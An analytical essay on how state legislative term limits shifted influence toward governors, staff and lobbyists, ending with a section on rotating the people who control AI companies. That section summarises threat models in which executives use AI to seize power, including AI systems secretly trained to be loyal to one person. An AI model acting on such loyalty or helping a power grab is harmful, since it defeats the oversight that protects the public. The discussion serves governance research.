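Nonpartisan staff have no vote and work for the legislature, so their influence can add to a member's own. For example, a budget analyst who remembers past prison contracts can help a new committee chair challenge the prisons agency.

California also showed how easily legislators can take influence away from expert staff. When they had to save money, they closed one research office and shrank two others, while largely protecting the aides who helped them politically. Staff influence is therefore less secure than that of governors, whose veto is harder to abolish, or lobbyists, whom legislators cannot dismiss.

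But the power to dismiss an adviser is of little use to a member who can't tell when the advice is bad. If the analyst tells the chair that only one contract is workable and she can't check, he has made the decision even though she casts the vote. He may do this honestly, because he has come to believe in the programme he has worked on for twenty years. Members are better protected if the analyst has to show them several options and they can ask someone else who knows the subject, such as a colleague.

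A chair who uses an analyst's figures to win a dispute with an agency and a chair who signs whatever the analyst gives her might both report that staff are "very influential", so surveys of staff influence can't distinguish them. The important difference is whether the chair would have made the same choice if she had known as much as the analyst, and no survey has measured that. In Ohio and Missouri, however, there is little sign that nonpartisan experts steered policy. New members there got much of their policy advice from partisan staff, whose first loyalty is to the leader or caucus that employs them.

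## Whether lobbyists gained power

Opponents of term limits predicted that lobbyists would gain power, and researchers still disagree about whether they did. Part of the trouble is that the claim can mean four things:

- Legislators consult lobbyists more often.
- More of the bills that lobbyists write or support become law.
- Lobbyists as a group have more influence over what the legislature does.
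- Some lobbyists gain influence while others lose it.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a new member might consult lobbyists about every bill but hear from both sides each time, so that neither side wins more often than before. There is fairly good evidence that legislators under term limits depend on lobbyists for information, and that the best-connected lobbyists lost some business because of the limits. The evidence on whether lobbyists as a group gained power is much weaker.

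### What lobbyists have to offer

*Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025), a review of research on lobbying, distinguishes lobbyists who offer personal connections from those who offer resources that help make policy, such as information. Term limits should make information more valuable and connections less so.

For example, a new member of the health committee may need the hospitals' lobbyist to explain how the state pays hospitals, supply figures, and draft an amendment.

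Connections, on the other hand, take time to build, and lobbyists lose them when the member leaves. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of members return at each election. Without a cap, a lobbyist then has to get to know 20 new members for every 100 seats, and a newcomer stays for an average of ten years. With a four-term cap, the lobbyist has to get to know 34, and they stay for about six years. Some newcomers won't meet lobbyists because they think lobbyists are corrupt.

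These connections can be worth a lot of money. *K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson 2022), a study of state lobbying, cites research finding that former US Senate staff who had become lobbyists lost an average of more than $180,000 in revenue from lobbying contracts when the senator they had worked for left office.

A fixed departure date may also make lobbyists less honest. Suppose a misleading claim would earn a lobbyist a $50,000 bonus, but the member will eventually find out and stop seeing him, and access to her is worth $10,000 a year. If she has ten years left in office, the lie costs him $100,000, more than the bonus. If she has two years left, it costs him only $20,000. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, the multi-state study led by the NCSL found that some lobbyists had become less careful about their credibility because they knew when their dealings with a legislator would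 end. A dishonest lobbyist still risks his reputation with other members, but that risk is less of a deterrent where members hardly know one another, as in Michigan after term limits.

### Whether legislators consult lobbyists more

The NCSL study also concluded that members under term limits, especially committee chairs, have to rely on lobbyists for policy expertise and on staff for institutional memory. In California, a few newcomers told Cain and Kousser that lobbyists had supplied nearly all of their first-year bills.

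Michigan offers better evidence of change, because the interviews there covered members from before and after the limits. Interest groups that recruit candidates replaced local officials as the key outside source of guidance. These ties are closer than those with a lobbyist who supplies facts, since a group that helped a member win her seat may also help decide whether she wins the next one.

But lobbyists are only one of several groups competing to supply the information members lack. In Ohio and Missouri, partisan staff seem to have supplied much of it. Hardwick's survey of agency heads found that legislators in states with limits asked agencies for information less often than legislators elsewhere, so inexperience doesn't lead members to ask every source more often. They may be asking lobbyists instead of agencies, but her survey didn't cover lobbyists.

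The amount of lobbying is weak evidence of who consults whom. According to GovLoop, a University of Missouri report by David Valentine, a former legislative staff member, found that term limits had increased lobbying in the state. That could mean members were seeking more advice, or just that lobbyists had to introduce themselves to more people.

### Whether lobbyists' bills pass more often

A lobbyist who writes a newcomer's bills gains power over the law only if the bills pass and would not have passed otherwise. Newcomers to California's Assembly were about as successful with their bills after term limits as before, so if lobbyists wrote more of those bills, more bills written by lobbyists became law. But nobody recorded how many bills lobbyists wrote for newcomers before term limits.

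Committees in California also stopped a smaller share of bills after term limits. This would have helped anyone trying to pass a bill, including lobbyists, but hurt lobbyists whose clients wanted a bill stopped. A company that likes the current law may have more trouble preserving it when committees are weak than when a single experienced chair can stop a hostile bill.

A better test would compare the text of bills with the "model bills" that interest groups circulate for legislators to copy. If copying rose in states with term limits but not in similar states without them, that would be good evidence that inexperienced members had let outside groups write more of the law. Showing that less professional legislatures copy more would not be enough, because their members have less pay, less time and fewer staff, and any of these could lead them to copy bills whether or not their terms are limited.

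### Which lobbyists lost business

The best evidence from official records concerns lobbyists who work for several clients. Many of these clients pay for access. A friendship with a powerful legislator is equally useful to a hospital, a casino and a builder, while detailed knowledge of hospital funding is useful mainly to the hospital. Strickland and Crosson therefore expected term limits, which force those legislators out, to make it harder for these lobbyists to attract clients. If clients were mostly paying for expertise, and inexperienced legislators gave more access to experts, the limits should have made it easier.

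They tested this with lists of registered lobbyists and clients from across the country between 1986 and 2013. For each state and year they drew a network in which two clients were linked if they shared a lobbyist. The density of the network is the number of links, *E*, divided by the number there would be if one lobbyist represented all *g* clients:

density = *E* / [*g*(*g* − 1) / 2]

For example, the first 20 entries on Alaska's list for 2000 contained 20 clients and three of 190 possible links, a density of 0.016. The first 20 entries for 2020 contained 18 clients and 11 of 153 possible links, a density of 0.072.

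The average density across the states rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011, so clients were increasingly sharing lobbyists. Term limits appear to have slowed this trend. Strickland and Crosson used difference-in-differences and found that density was about 0.0053 lower in states with limits than in similar states without them, which is about a third of the average rise. In a state with 100 clients, this would mean about 26 fewer links, compared with 158 at the 2011 average. (Their article compares the effect with an average density of 0.00307, but this is probably a misprint, because it is far below both of the averages they give elsewhere.)

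This study isolates the effect of term limits better than the surveys do. Density moved in parallel in the two groups of states before the limits took effect, and the result held when Strickland and Crosson allowed each state its own trend over time. They also found that density fell when turnover rose for any reason. This supports their explanation, since a friendship with a legislator loses its value whenever the legislator leaves, whatever the cause.

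In that second analysis, an increase in turnover of about ten percentage points would reduce the number of links in a state with 100 clients from 248 to about 225. Strickland and Crosson describe this as the loss of about 23 contracts, but the number of contracts lost could be much smaller, because a lobbyist with ten clients accounts for 45 links and losing one of those clients removes nine.

They argue that this change may help a wider range of interests be heard. Lobbyists with many clients tend to charge more, and businesses hire them more often than poorer groups do. Such lobbyists can also have conflicting loyalties. One study they cite found 220 state lobbyists who represented both tobacco and health-care interests.

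Poorer groups did not necessarily gain, because term limits may have weakened the best-connected lobbyists without weakening the wealthiest clients. If no single lobbyist knows most of the chamber, a group may need several to reach it, which a large company can afford and a small charity can't. In an earlier article, *America's Crowded Statehouses*, Strickland found that the average organisation had hired more and more lobbyists since the late 1980s. PoliSciData's summary of that research, *More Interest Groups But More Lobbyists*, lists term limits among the main causes.

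### Former legislators who become lobbyists

Bradford Fitch had warned that term limits would turn legislators into lobbyists, while Greg Weiner expected these lobbyists' contacts to lose value as their friends also left office. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* reported on Florida legislators who had reached their limit and then returned to the state capital to lobby, as Fitch had warned.

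The wider evidence fits Weiner's account better. Strickland and Crosson cite another of Strickland's studies, which found that former legislators were less likely to register as lobbyists in states with higher turnover. That study measured overall turnover rather than term limits, but the limits should have a similar effect if they affect lobbying by ending friendships.

Term limits can increase the number of former legislators who become lobbyists even if a smaller share of them do, because more legislators leave office. Suppose turnover in a 100-seat chamber rises from 20 to 34 per cent, while the share of departing members who become lobbyists falls from 15 to 10 per cent. The chamber would then produce 3.4 new lobbyists at each election instead of 3. Each would have fewer useful contacts but would still know how the legislature works.

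Former legislators may also matter less than former staff. A survey of state lobbyists conducted in 2018 and 2019 drew more than 1,200 responses from all 50 states (Benjamin, Lovrich and colleagues, *Outside Looking In*, 2022). About 6 per cent of respondents (72) were former legislators, and about 24 per cent (288) were former legislative aides and committee staff. Respondents may not be typical of all lobbyists, but a difference that large suggests that more lobbyists are former staff than former legislators. Term limits don't apply to staff, though an aide may have to look for a new job when the legislator she works for leaves.

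### Where donors sent their money

Campaign contributions are another record of whom interest groups think they need to influence. Apollonio and La Raja assume that donations reflect donors' beliefs about who has power. Donors have a reason to get those beliefs right because they lose money when they are wrong. But if groups give mainly to help candidates who already agree with them, the amounts reflect shared opinions rather than power.

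The table gives average donations in the eight states they compared, per 1,000 district residents and in 2002 dollars.

| Recipients | States with limits, before | States with limits, after | States without limits, earlier election | States without limits, later election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | $2,646 | $1,196 | $1,420 | $2,516 |
| Chairs of powerful committees | $1,138 | $660 | $794 | $899 |
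| Other members | $839 | $693 | $724 | $790 |
| All members | $983 | $690 | $763 | $891 |

Donations to the average member fell by $293 in states with term limits and rose by $128 in states without them. When Apollonio and La Raja controlled for other factors, they found that limits reduced donations to lower-house members by $517 per 1,000 residents, or more than $200,000 for a member of California's Assembly. They found no clear drop for upper-house members.

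Supporters of term limits had predicted this result, reasoning that interest groups would pay less for a legislator who would soon be gone. But the groups may also have been spreading the same money more widely. Before term limits, a donor could give a large sum to a party leader and rely on her to deliver her members' votes. Once leaders were weaker and changed more often, it made sense to give smaller sums to many members. An earlier study that Apollonio and La Raja cite found that tobacco companies spent as much as before but spread the money among more legislators.

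*Term limits and the tobacco industry* examined tobacco companies' internal documents as well as their donations between 1988 and 2002. It concluded that term limits appeared to have increased the industry's access to legislators, which some people had expected them to reduce. The study covers only one industry, and access isn't the same as influence, but the finding shows that donors aren't necessarily getting less when the average donation falls.

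The figures also cover only incumbents running for re-election. Term limits create more races without an incumbent, and donors may have moved some money to the candidates in those races, where this study could not count it.

England, in *Term limits and interest group influence*, reached a different result from data on 24 states between 1998 and 2008. States with limits had more lobbyists and more campaign contributions than states without them, but this may have been true before the limits. In Apollonio and La Raja's sample, donations were already higher in the states with limits before the limits forced anyone to leave. Nearly all the states with term limits also adopted them by ballot initiative, and states that allow initiatives have about 17 per cent more interest groups than other states, according to research that Strickland and Crosson cite. Apollonio and La Raja's comparison better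 separates the effect of the limits from these older differences, though it covers fewer states and years.

### Whether lobbyists as a group gained influence

Lobbyists themselves have reported that interest groups gained power. Moncrief and Thompson (2001), in *Lobbyists' Views on Term Limits*, surveyed lobbyists in five states with limits, who believed that power had moved from the legislature to the executive branch and other outside actors. *On the Outside Looking In* (2001), an article on what appears to be the same survey, describes a strong consensus that governors, agencies and interest groups had all gained. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 74 per cent of the lobbyists said legislators knew less about the issues than before, and more than 60 per cent said interest groups had more clout.

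Lobbyists are well placed to notice such a change, but the survey included no states without limits, where lobbyists may also have felt that they gained influence in the 1990s. Lobbyists also have a professional reason to say they gained influence, because clients hire them for it. The survey took place soon after the first departures, before legislatures had much time to adapt.

Legislators gave a different account when surveyed. Carey, Niemi and Powell did not mention a gain for interest groups in their summary of their 1995 survey of all 50 states, and neither did Carey, Niemi and colleagues in their summary of the 2002 survey. Wikisum's notes on a draft of the later study seem to list interest groups among those the limits affected little. Pew reported that the 2002 survey supported the view that members were giving up power to governors and lobbyists, but Pew may have been referring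 only to the finding about governors.

These surveys have the advantage of including states without term limits, but legislators have their own reasons not to be candid, and few would like to admit that lobbyists tell them what to do. They may also not notice a lobbyist's influence. A member who gets all her information about a bill from one lobbyist may sincerely believe that she made up her own mind.

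Supporters of term limits doubt that the limits gave lobbyists more power, because most lobbyists opposed them. This Is Common Sense's *A Stake Through the Heart* cites a survey by the Council of State Governments in which 86 per cent of lobbyists opposed term limits, compared with 76 per cent of politicians. The Cato Institute says that large, heavily regulated companies and unions also tended to oppose them.

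One answer is that the surveyed lobbyists were already established. They had spent years building friendships that the limits would end, so they could lose even if lobbying as a whole became more powerful. The people who would take their clients might not have started lobbying yet. Established lobbyists also complain about repeatedly having to educate new members, and they can dislike a reform that makes their job harder even if it makes them more influential.

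The opposition of companies and unions is harder to explain this way, because they could hire different lobbyists. But they may have preferred a system they understood. Their opposition shows only what they expected from term limits. The tobacco companies had thought the limits might either reduce or increase their influence, and their access seems to have grown.

The lobbyists' opposition is therefore decent evidence that their connections were valuable and that term limits threatened those connections, which agrees with Strickland and Crosson's findings. But we can't infer much from it about whether lobbyists as a group became weaker. The studies of contracts and donations don't settle that question either, because they don't measure whether laws moved closer to what the clients wanted. Lobbyists may have gained power overall, but this is unproven, and the evidence for it is mainly what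 lobbyists said about themselves.

Lobbyists could also keep their influence without gaining any over legislators. Groll and O'Halloran cite research showing that interest groups choose whom to lobby based on where lawmakers have placed authority. If term limits moved power to governors and agencies, a company could lobby them. Agencies that lack expertise or staff may rely on the industries they regulate, much as a new committee chair relies on the hospitals' lobbyist.

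## Whether longer limits and more staff prevent the shift

Term limits may have shifted power to governors only because states wrote the limits badly. A six-year cap makes members leave soon after they have learned the job. A longer cap or more staff might prevent the shift, in which case it should be smaller in states where members can serve longer or have more staff. There is fairly good evidence that longer service makes members less dependent on other people's knowledge, but it is less clear that this protects the legislature's influence.

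### Professional and part-time legislatures

Kousser expected professional legislatures to lose the most from term limits. Other researchers, whom Butcher cites, thought these legislatures' greater resources would soften the effects. Some part-time legislatures had little professionalism for term limits to undo.

Kousser's budget results don't clearly support either side. Legislatures made fewer changes to governors' budgets after term limits both in California, where serving is a full-time job, and in Maine, where it is part-time. According to Wikisum's student notes on his book, less professional legislatures had less influence over the budget in general. A part-time legislature could therefore lose less influence than a professional one and still end up weaker. To use invented numbers, a professional legislature might go from changing 20 per cent of the governor's budget to 12 per cent,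 while a part-time one goes from 10 to 7.

Butcher asked legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Oklahoma how much they relied on state agency workers when forming opinions. In an analysis of 88 answers, members of more professional legislatures reported relying on them less, as did members with more experience. The result for professionalism is weak because it comes from only four states, which differ in many other ways. The result for experience is more convincing because members of the same legislature differ in experience.

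Butcher estimated that members go from relying on agencies "a lot" to relying on them only "a little" after six to eight years. Under a six-year cap, members leave the chamber before or just as this happens. A 12-year cap would give them at least four years in the chamber after the change. But the members who stay for eight years may have relied less on agencies from the start.

Oklahoma's longer cap did not seem to make its members more independent of agencies. They may serve 12 years in total, but 20 of the 23 whom Butcher interviewed relied on agencies at least to some extent. So did 15 of 23 in Ohio and 7 of 13 in Nebraska, which both cap service at eight years in a chamber. These samples are small, and members across the four states had served only about three years on average. A longer cap can't help members who leave early or have only just arrived.

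### Why a shorter maximum can mean longer careers

California's 1990 limits allowed three two-year terms in the Assembly and two four-year terms in the Senate, or 14 years in total (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 28*, 2012). In June 2012, voters approved Proposition 28, which cut the total to 12 years but let members serve all 12 in one chamber. It passed with 61 per cent of the vote (*Limits on Legislators' Terms in Office*, 2012).

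Although the maximum fell, the average career could become longer. The Assembly has 80 seats and the Senate only 40, so most Assembly members could never have served the full 14 years. Suppose that everyone stays as long as the law allows and that every new senator comes from the Assembly. Under the old limits, about 13.3 Assembly seats would open each year (80 ÷ 6), but only five Senate seats (40 ÷ 8). Three in eight departing Assembly members could then move to the Senate and serve 14 years in total, while the other five would leave after six. The average career would be:

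(3/8 × 14) + (5/8 × 6) = 9 years

Under Proposition 28, every member could serve 12.

In 2022, Michigan's voters also replaced limits of six years in the house and eight in the senate with a limit of 12 years in total, served in either chamber or both. Michigan has 110 house seats and 38 senate seats, so the same calculation gives an average of about eight years in the legislature under the old limits.

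In 2020, Arkansas voters instead replaced a lifetime limit of 16 years with a limit of 12 consecutive years for newly elected members, who can return after four years out. This shortened the longest possible unbroken career but allowed a longer total career.

The earlier example, in which 80 per cent of members return whenever the law allows, shows how much experience a longer cap could keep in a single chamber.

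| Cap in one chamber | Turnover | Average years already served | Members who have served at least six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 41% | 1.7 | 0% |
| 8 years | 34% | 2.5 | 17% |
| 12 years | 27% | 3.7 | 34% |
| No cap | 20% | 8.0 | 51% |

Raising the cap from six years to 12 more than doubles average experience, though the average is still less than half what it would be without a cap. The gain in the last column may matter more, because with a 12-year cap a third of members have reached the stage at which Butcher found that members begin to rely less on agencies.

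### What has happened in California since 2012

Assembly turnover fell from 50 per cent in 2012 to 8 per cent in 2018, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's post *New Term Limits Add Stability to the State Legislature* (2018). Average experience rose in the Assembly but fell in the Senate, probably because a member who spends 12 years in the Assembly can't take that experience to the Senate. California had relied on experienced senators to repair the Assembly's bills, so the Senate's loss of experience was a drawback.

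The fall in turnover is larger than the long-term effect of the longer limits. New district lines and a new primary system probably added to California's turnover in 2012. In 2018, the limits forced almost nobody out of the Assembly, because members first elected in 2010 or earlier had already reached the old six-year cap and those first elected in 2012 could stay until 2024. Turnover was therefore bound to rise again once the 2012 group had to leave.

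These figures also don't measure whether the legislature regained influence over the governor. To find out, researchers could repeat Cain and Kousser's line-by-line comparison of budgets for the years since 2012. They would have to allow for party control, because Democrats won large majorities in both chambers and the governorship in 2018, and a legislature might change little in a governor's budget because it agrees with him. In Michigan, the first lower-house members to serve a fourth term under the new rule began it only in January 2025.

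California's Proposition 28 applied only to people first elected after it passed, so members serving in 2012 did not gain extra years. A Hoover Institution commentary nevertheless called it a "ballot sleight-of-hand" that rewarded legislators while claiming to punish them, and the president of U.S. Term Limits wrote the official argument against it. But Cain and Kousser had recommended a similar change in 2004, allowing 14 years in total in either house, which PPIC described as a "minor reform".

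### Whether lenient limits protect a legislature

Besides the number of years, a term limit's strictness also depends on whether time in each chamber counts separately and whether members may return. Butcher compared 12 states that have term limits with five that don't, and grouped the limits by these two rules. The most lenient laws count each chamber separately and let members come back. In Ohio, for example, a member can serve eight years in the house and eight in the senate, then run for the house again.

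Ordinary members in these lenient states had about as much legislative experience as members in states without limits, while members under stricter limits had significantly less. Most of the lenient states have eight-year caps, so how a state counts the years can matter as much as how many it allows. The right to return may do little on its own, since few of Nebraska's senators have used it, but it is more useful in states where members can move to a second chamber in the meantime.

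Lenient limits did not prevent an early shift of power to the governors of Colorado and Maine. Kousser found that both states' legislatures made fewer changes to their governors' budgets after the limits took effect. His results come from a period when few members had yet had time to leave and return, so the shift might have faded later.

Butcher's newer evidence somewhat supports that idea. In budget data from 2008 to 2018, governors in states with and without limits did not clearly differ in how successful they were or how much spending they vetoed. The formal budget powers of each branch mattered much more. But Butcher compared different states long after the limits took effect, whereas Kousser compared the same states before and after. If a strong legislature had fallen to the national average, it would look normal in Butcher's comparison. The two studies therefore leave open whether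 legislatures recovered.

Butcher concluded that legislatures had "largely adapted", but a legislature can adapt and keep passing laws and budgets while other people gain more say over what is in them. Members made up for their inexperience by relying on agencies, lobbyists and staff. Committees under the strictest limits took at least 50 per cent longer to consider bills, which suggests that members took the work seriously, but these committees were less successful at stopping weak bills. Butcher describes the governor as a last check on the ones that got through.

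### Training, mentoring and committee changes

Legislatures with term limits have tried to help members learn faster and use their time better. Niemi and Rulison concluded that training, experienced staff and early preparation of leaders had "somewhat mitigated" the harm. They warned that these measures take great effort and might still not make up for the lost years.

For a study that Garty and colleagues wrote for North Dakota's legislature, consultants asked 86 of the 141 legislators in late 2025 about many such remedies.

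| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Legislators who expected it to help significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, better orientation | Newcomers don't know the procedures | 65% |
| Formal mentoring for new members | Few veterans are left to learn from | 64% |
| Choosing leaders earlier | Leaders have little time to learn the job | 49% |
| Keeping committee assignments between sessions | Members don't stay with a subject long enough | 70% |
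| More support from central staff | Members don't know why past decisions were made | 86% |

The percentages combine "significant" and "very significant" answers. They aren't strictly comparable, because the survey asked about the remedies in separate questions with different aims. They also reflect what legislators expected, not whether the remedies work.

It is hard to show how much orientation courses help. Niemi and Rulison report that nearly all legislatures with term limits introduced training, so few remain without it for comparison. Courses can explain procedure more easily than policy or how to deal with colleagues, and California's newcomers took much longer to learn those two things.

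Mentoring comes closer to replacing what a newcomer would have learned from a veteran. North Dakota's leaders suggested using former members as mentors, and 63 per cent of the surveyed legislators expected this to help significantly. But some former members may have become lobbyists, and mentoring would give them early access to the newest legislators. The record of California's committee chairs suggests that general experience is useful, but it isn't a test of mentoring.

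Choosing leaders early gives them time to prepare, but members must judge their colleagues before they know them well. In Florida, for example, new members pick a speaker five years ahead. Short tenure may also be a smaller problem than it appears. Butcher found that leaders in states with limits kept their posts for about as long as leaders elsewhere but had less legislative experience when they took over, although Garty and colleagues describe leadership posts in those states as often changing hands every two years. Earlier selection would help with this inexperience only if future leaders used the extra time to learn.

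Reorganising committees could help members specialise. North Dakota's legislature holds its regular session every other year and uses different committees between sessions. Garty and colleagues recommend matching the two sets, so that a member who works on school funding during the session can continue afterwards. This addresses a problem that Cain and Kousser found in California, where members moved quickly from one committee to another. But they did not test whether longer assignments would lead to better screening of bills.

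North Dakota could also meet every year. An eight-year member now attends four regular sessions, each limited to 80 days. In the survey, legislators were asked about annual sessions that would keep the limit of 80 days every two years, and 53 per cent thought these would help members gain experience faster. Members would still spend at most 320 days in session over eight years, but they would have shorter gaps in which to forget what they had learned.

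### North Dakota's forecasts

North Dakota is unusual in preparing for term limits before they have removed anyone. The limits are expected to remove about a third of sitting members in 2028 and half in 2030, so the April 2026 study by Garty and colleagues can only forecast their effects.

In the survey, 42 per cent of legislators expected executive agencies to gain the most influence, and 41 per cent expected lobbyists and associations to. Only 10 per cent named constituents, and 2 per cent named the Legislative Council, the legislature's central staff. Legislators may hold these expectations partly because the opponents originally predicted the same thing. Before the survey, the consultants also interviewed legislative leaders and showed them a list of likely effects from earlier research, including "shifts in power and influence".

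The legislators' answers about their current sources of information are more useful because they draw on experience. About 52 per cent said legislators relied "very significantly" on colleagues to understand bills, compared with 49 per cent for the Legislative Council, 33 per cent for lobbyists and 17 per cent for agencies. Term limits will therefore remove many of the people whose advice members now rely on most.

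The survey also suggests that few members will serve the full 16 years that North Dakota allows across its two chambers. Asked whether they would run for the other chamber when they reached their limit, 55 per cent said this was "not at all likely", and 23 per cent said they would definitely or probably run. If they do as they expect, most will serve closer to eight years than 16.

The public was not worried enough to drop its support for term limits. In a January 2026 survey of 600 residents, 84 per cent supported legislative term limits at the start of the questionnaire and 80 per cent did at the end. Forty per cent wrongly thought the law covered members of Congress, but 59 per cent knew that it applied to state legislators, so confusion can't explain most of the support.

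### Adding staff who will outlast the members

North Dakota has had one of the smallest legislative staffs in the country. After voters approved term limits, its Legislative Council planned to add 25 positions in 2025 and another 25 in 2027. Only the first 25 have been approved, although Garty and colleagues describe the whole expansion as approved. The Council's director told a committee in April 2026 that the 2027 request would probably be smaller than planned, according to North Dakota Legislative Management's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

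Many of the new staff belong to a Policy and Program Evaluation Division. Ten policy analysts will work permanently with the standing committees, as budget analysts already do with the committees that approve spending. Four evaluators will examine how state programmes are working, and have begun with a large study of the child care system. By April 2026, the Council had hired the division's director, seven of the analysts and three of the evaluators.

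An analyst can tell a new committee chair what the legislature tried before, and an evaluator can give her evidence about a programme from outside the agency that runs it. Neither job has yet been tested by the departures that the limits will cause. California's Senate is a reason for caution, because its committees became worse at stopping weak bills even though their chief consultants had become more experienced.

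The new staff could also become insiders that members depend on, and North Dakota's legislators seem to expect some of this. In the survey, 87 per cent thought the Legislative Council would gain significant influence because of term limits, and similar shares thought the same of lobbyists (85 per cent) and agencies (84 per cent).

One reply is that analysts work for the legislature and, unlike agency officials or lobbyists, have no programme or client to protect. Their knowledge therefore strengthens the legislature, as long as members still decide what they want.

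That condition is easier to meet if members can see what the staff see. In North Dakota, bill drafting is confidential until a member introduces the bill, so staff may know that several members are working on the same idea when the members don't. Garty and colleagues recommend letting legislators see one another's drafting requests, mainly to reduce duplicate bills. This would also remove one advantage staff have over members.

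Written records can reduce dependence on individual staff too. The Legislative Council has set up a public web page that sorts its memos and guides by topic, and it is digitising older documents. A new chair, a reporter or a lobbyist can use these to check an analyst's account of a past decision. But records rarely show which compromises members considered and rejected, or whose support a bill needed.

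The legislature also has to keep the staff it hires. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that constant turnover had made California's legislature a less attractive place for a career, and that many top aides had left for other government jobs or to become lobbyists and consultants. Those aides took the knowledge they were supposed to preserve for the legislature to the agencies and interest groups that were trying to influence it.

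## Whether rotating the people who control AI would empower technical staff

State legislatures had to look for new sources of expertise after voters limited their members' terms. An AI company already has plenty of expertise, but most of it belongs to technical staff who don't have the final say. They are the engineers, researchers and security specialists who build and run an AI system and report on it to its controllers. The controllers are the people with formal authority to approve, change or stop the system's training, instructions and use.

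One proposal is to give the people who control AI fixed terms, so that nobody holds that power long enough to become corrupt or impossible to remove. But if they come and go while the technical staff remain, real authority might shift to the staff. No study appears to have tested this. The available evidence is an economic model of authority, state legislatures' experience with term limits, and a few cases in which people overseeing AI companies learned too little or too late.

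### The case for fixed terms

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officials could use advanced AI to seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced those people might obey a single person. A chief executive could also have AI systems secretly train later systems to be loyal to him, and those later systems could eventually run weapons or government offices.

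A leader who stays for many years has more time to arrange all this and to surround himself with loyal colleagues. Fixed terms could limit that time, but Davidson and colleagues don't include them among their recommended mitigations. They prefer to divide power among people who serve at the same time, through strong independent boards, separate teams for different stages of development, and outside auditors. They also suggest that if a country combined its AI development into a single project, the legislature could approve who is appointed to the top posts and who is removed from them.

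Rotation also gives more people a chance to stage a coup. Suppose 5 per cent of leaders would seize power if they had the chance. The risk is 5 per cent with one leader, but if four leaders in a row all have the chance, the risk that at least one seizes power rises to 19 per cent. Rotation therefore helps against coups mainly if power corrupts people gradually, or if a coup takes longer to prepare than a term lasts.

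Rotation may also fail to remove everyone who could misuse AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical coup by an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's newest system. A fixed term for the executive would remove the executive but leave the researchers in place.

The closest explicit proposal is in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which recommends a body that could veto harmful uses of AI research. Its members would serve terms of two or three years, with at most two terms in a row, and the terms would be staggered so that some experienced members always remained. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) would limit how long AI systems, rather than their controllers, hold decision-making authority.

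Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has something similar. Its stockholders share the power to elect its board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of five trustees. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers frequently re-evaluate them. They can be re-elected, so there is no term limit. Anthropic has announced that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, have concluded their terms.

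### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's observations about officials and their masters into a mathematical model. Applied to an AI developer, it has a controller who chooses among several possible projects and staff who advise her. At first the projects all look alike, and some would turn out badly enough that nobody would pick one at random. The controller learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the staff learn it with probability *e*. There are then three possible results:

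- If the controller is informed, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the staff recommend.
- If only the staff are informed, they recommend the project they like best. She accepts it, because it is better for her than doing nothing.
- If nobody is informed, nothing happens.

The staff therefore decide in practice with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the controller could overrule them every time. What this costs her depends on how far their aims agree. If her own best choice is worth 1 to her and the staff's favourite is worth *a* on average, her expected value is:

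*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*

Suppose, using invented figures, that staff are informed 90 per cent of the time, a veteran controller 70 per cent and a newcomer 30 per cent.

| | Veteran (*E* = 0.7) | Newcomer (*E* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that staff decide in practice | 27% | 63% |
| Controller's expected value if *a* = 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.804 |
| Controller's expected value if *a* = 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.426 |

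Replacing the veteran more than doubles the staff's real authority, whether the staff mostly want what the controller wants or mostly don't. But she loses only about 12 per cent of her expected value in the first case, and about 44 per cent in the second. The shift in power is therefore a poor guide to the harm. A controller who wants a safe system may lose very little by relying on security specialists who want the same thing, but she would lose more by relying on researchers who want to release their model before a rival does.

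The example treats *E* and *e* as fixed, but in the full model both sides choose how hard to search for information. Staff search harder when the controller is less likely to overrule them, so a less informed controller may get better proposals. Aghion and Tirole show that she could end up better or worse off overall. For instance, suppose the staff's chance of being informed always equals the controller's chance of being uninformed. If *a* is 0.8, replacing a controller who is informed 40 per cent of the time with one who is informed 10 per cent of the time raises the controller's expected value from 0.688 to 0.748, before counting the effort she spends on searching. If *a* is 0.2, it falls from 0.472 to 0.262. So rotation could help, but only if staff and controllers largely agree and the controllers knew little before rotation.

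In the model, staff also have a reason not to brief a newcomer. If they share what they know, she can more easily learn the rest and overrule them. Aghion and Tirole find that staff gain from sharing only if the fraction of their preferred outcome they would get from the controller's favourite project is greater than the probability that they are informed. Staff who are informed 90 per cent of the time would share only if her choice gave them more than 90 per cent of the benefit they would get from their own choice. This part of the model leaves out that a company can dismiss people for hiding things, though a newcomer is less likely to notice that something is missing.

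According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates gain real authority when their superior has too many decisions to make or too little time for each, or when several superiors must all agree before intervening. Davidson and colleagues advise dividing power at the top. Requiring several people's approval makes it harder for one leader to misuse an AI system, but it could also make it harder for the controllers to overrule their staff.

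### How closely an AI developer resembles a legislature

| In a state capitol | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Directors and trustees | They are few, and the public doesn't elect them |
| Governor | Chief executive | The board can dismiss the chief executive |
| Agency officials | Engineers and researchers who run the AI systems | They also advise the controllers |
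| Nonpartisan staff | Internal safety and audit teams | They usually work for the managers they check |
| Lobbyists | Investors, large customers and suppliers | Some investors help to elect the board |

The best-supported finding from the states is that governors gained power when legislators had to leave. If the comparison holds, rotating only the directors of an AI company would mainly strengthen the chief executive, who would know more than the directors and could wait for them to leave. Technical staff would have more to gain if the chief executive also had a fixed term.

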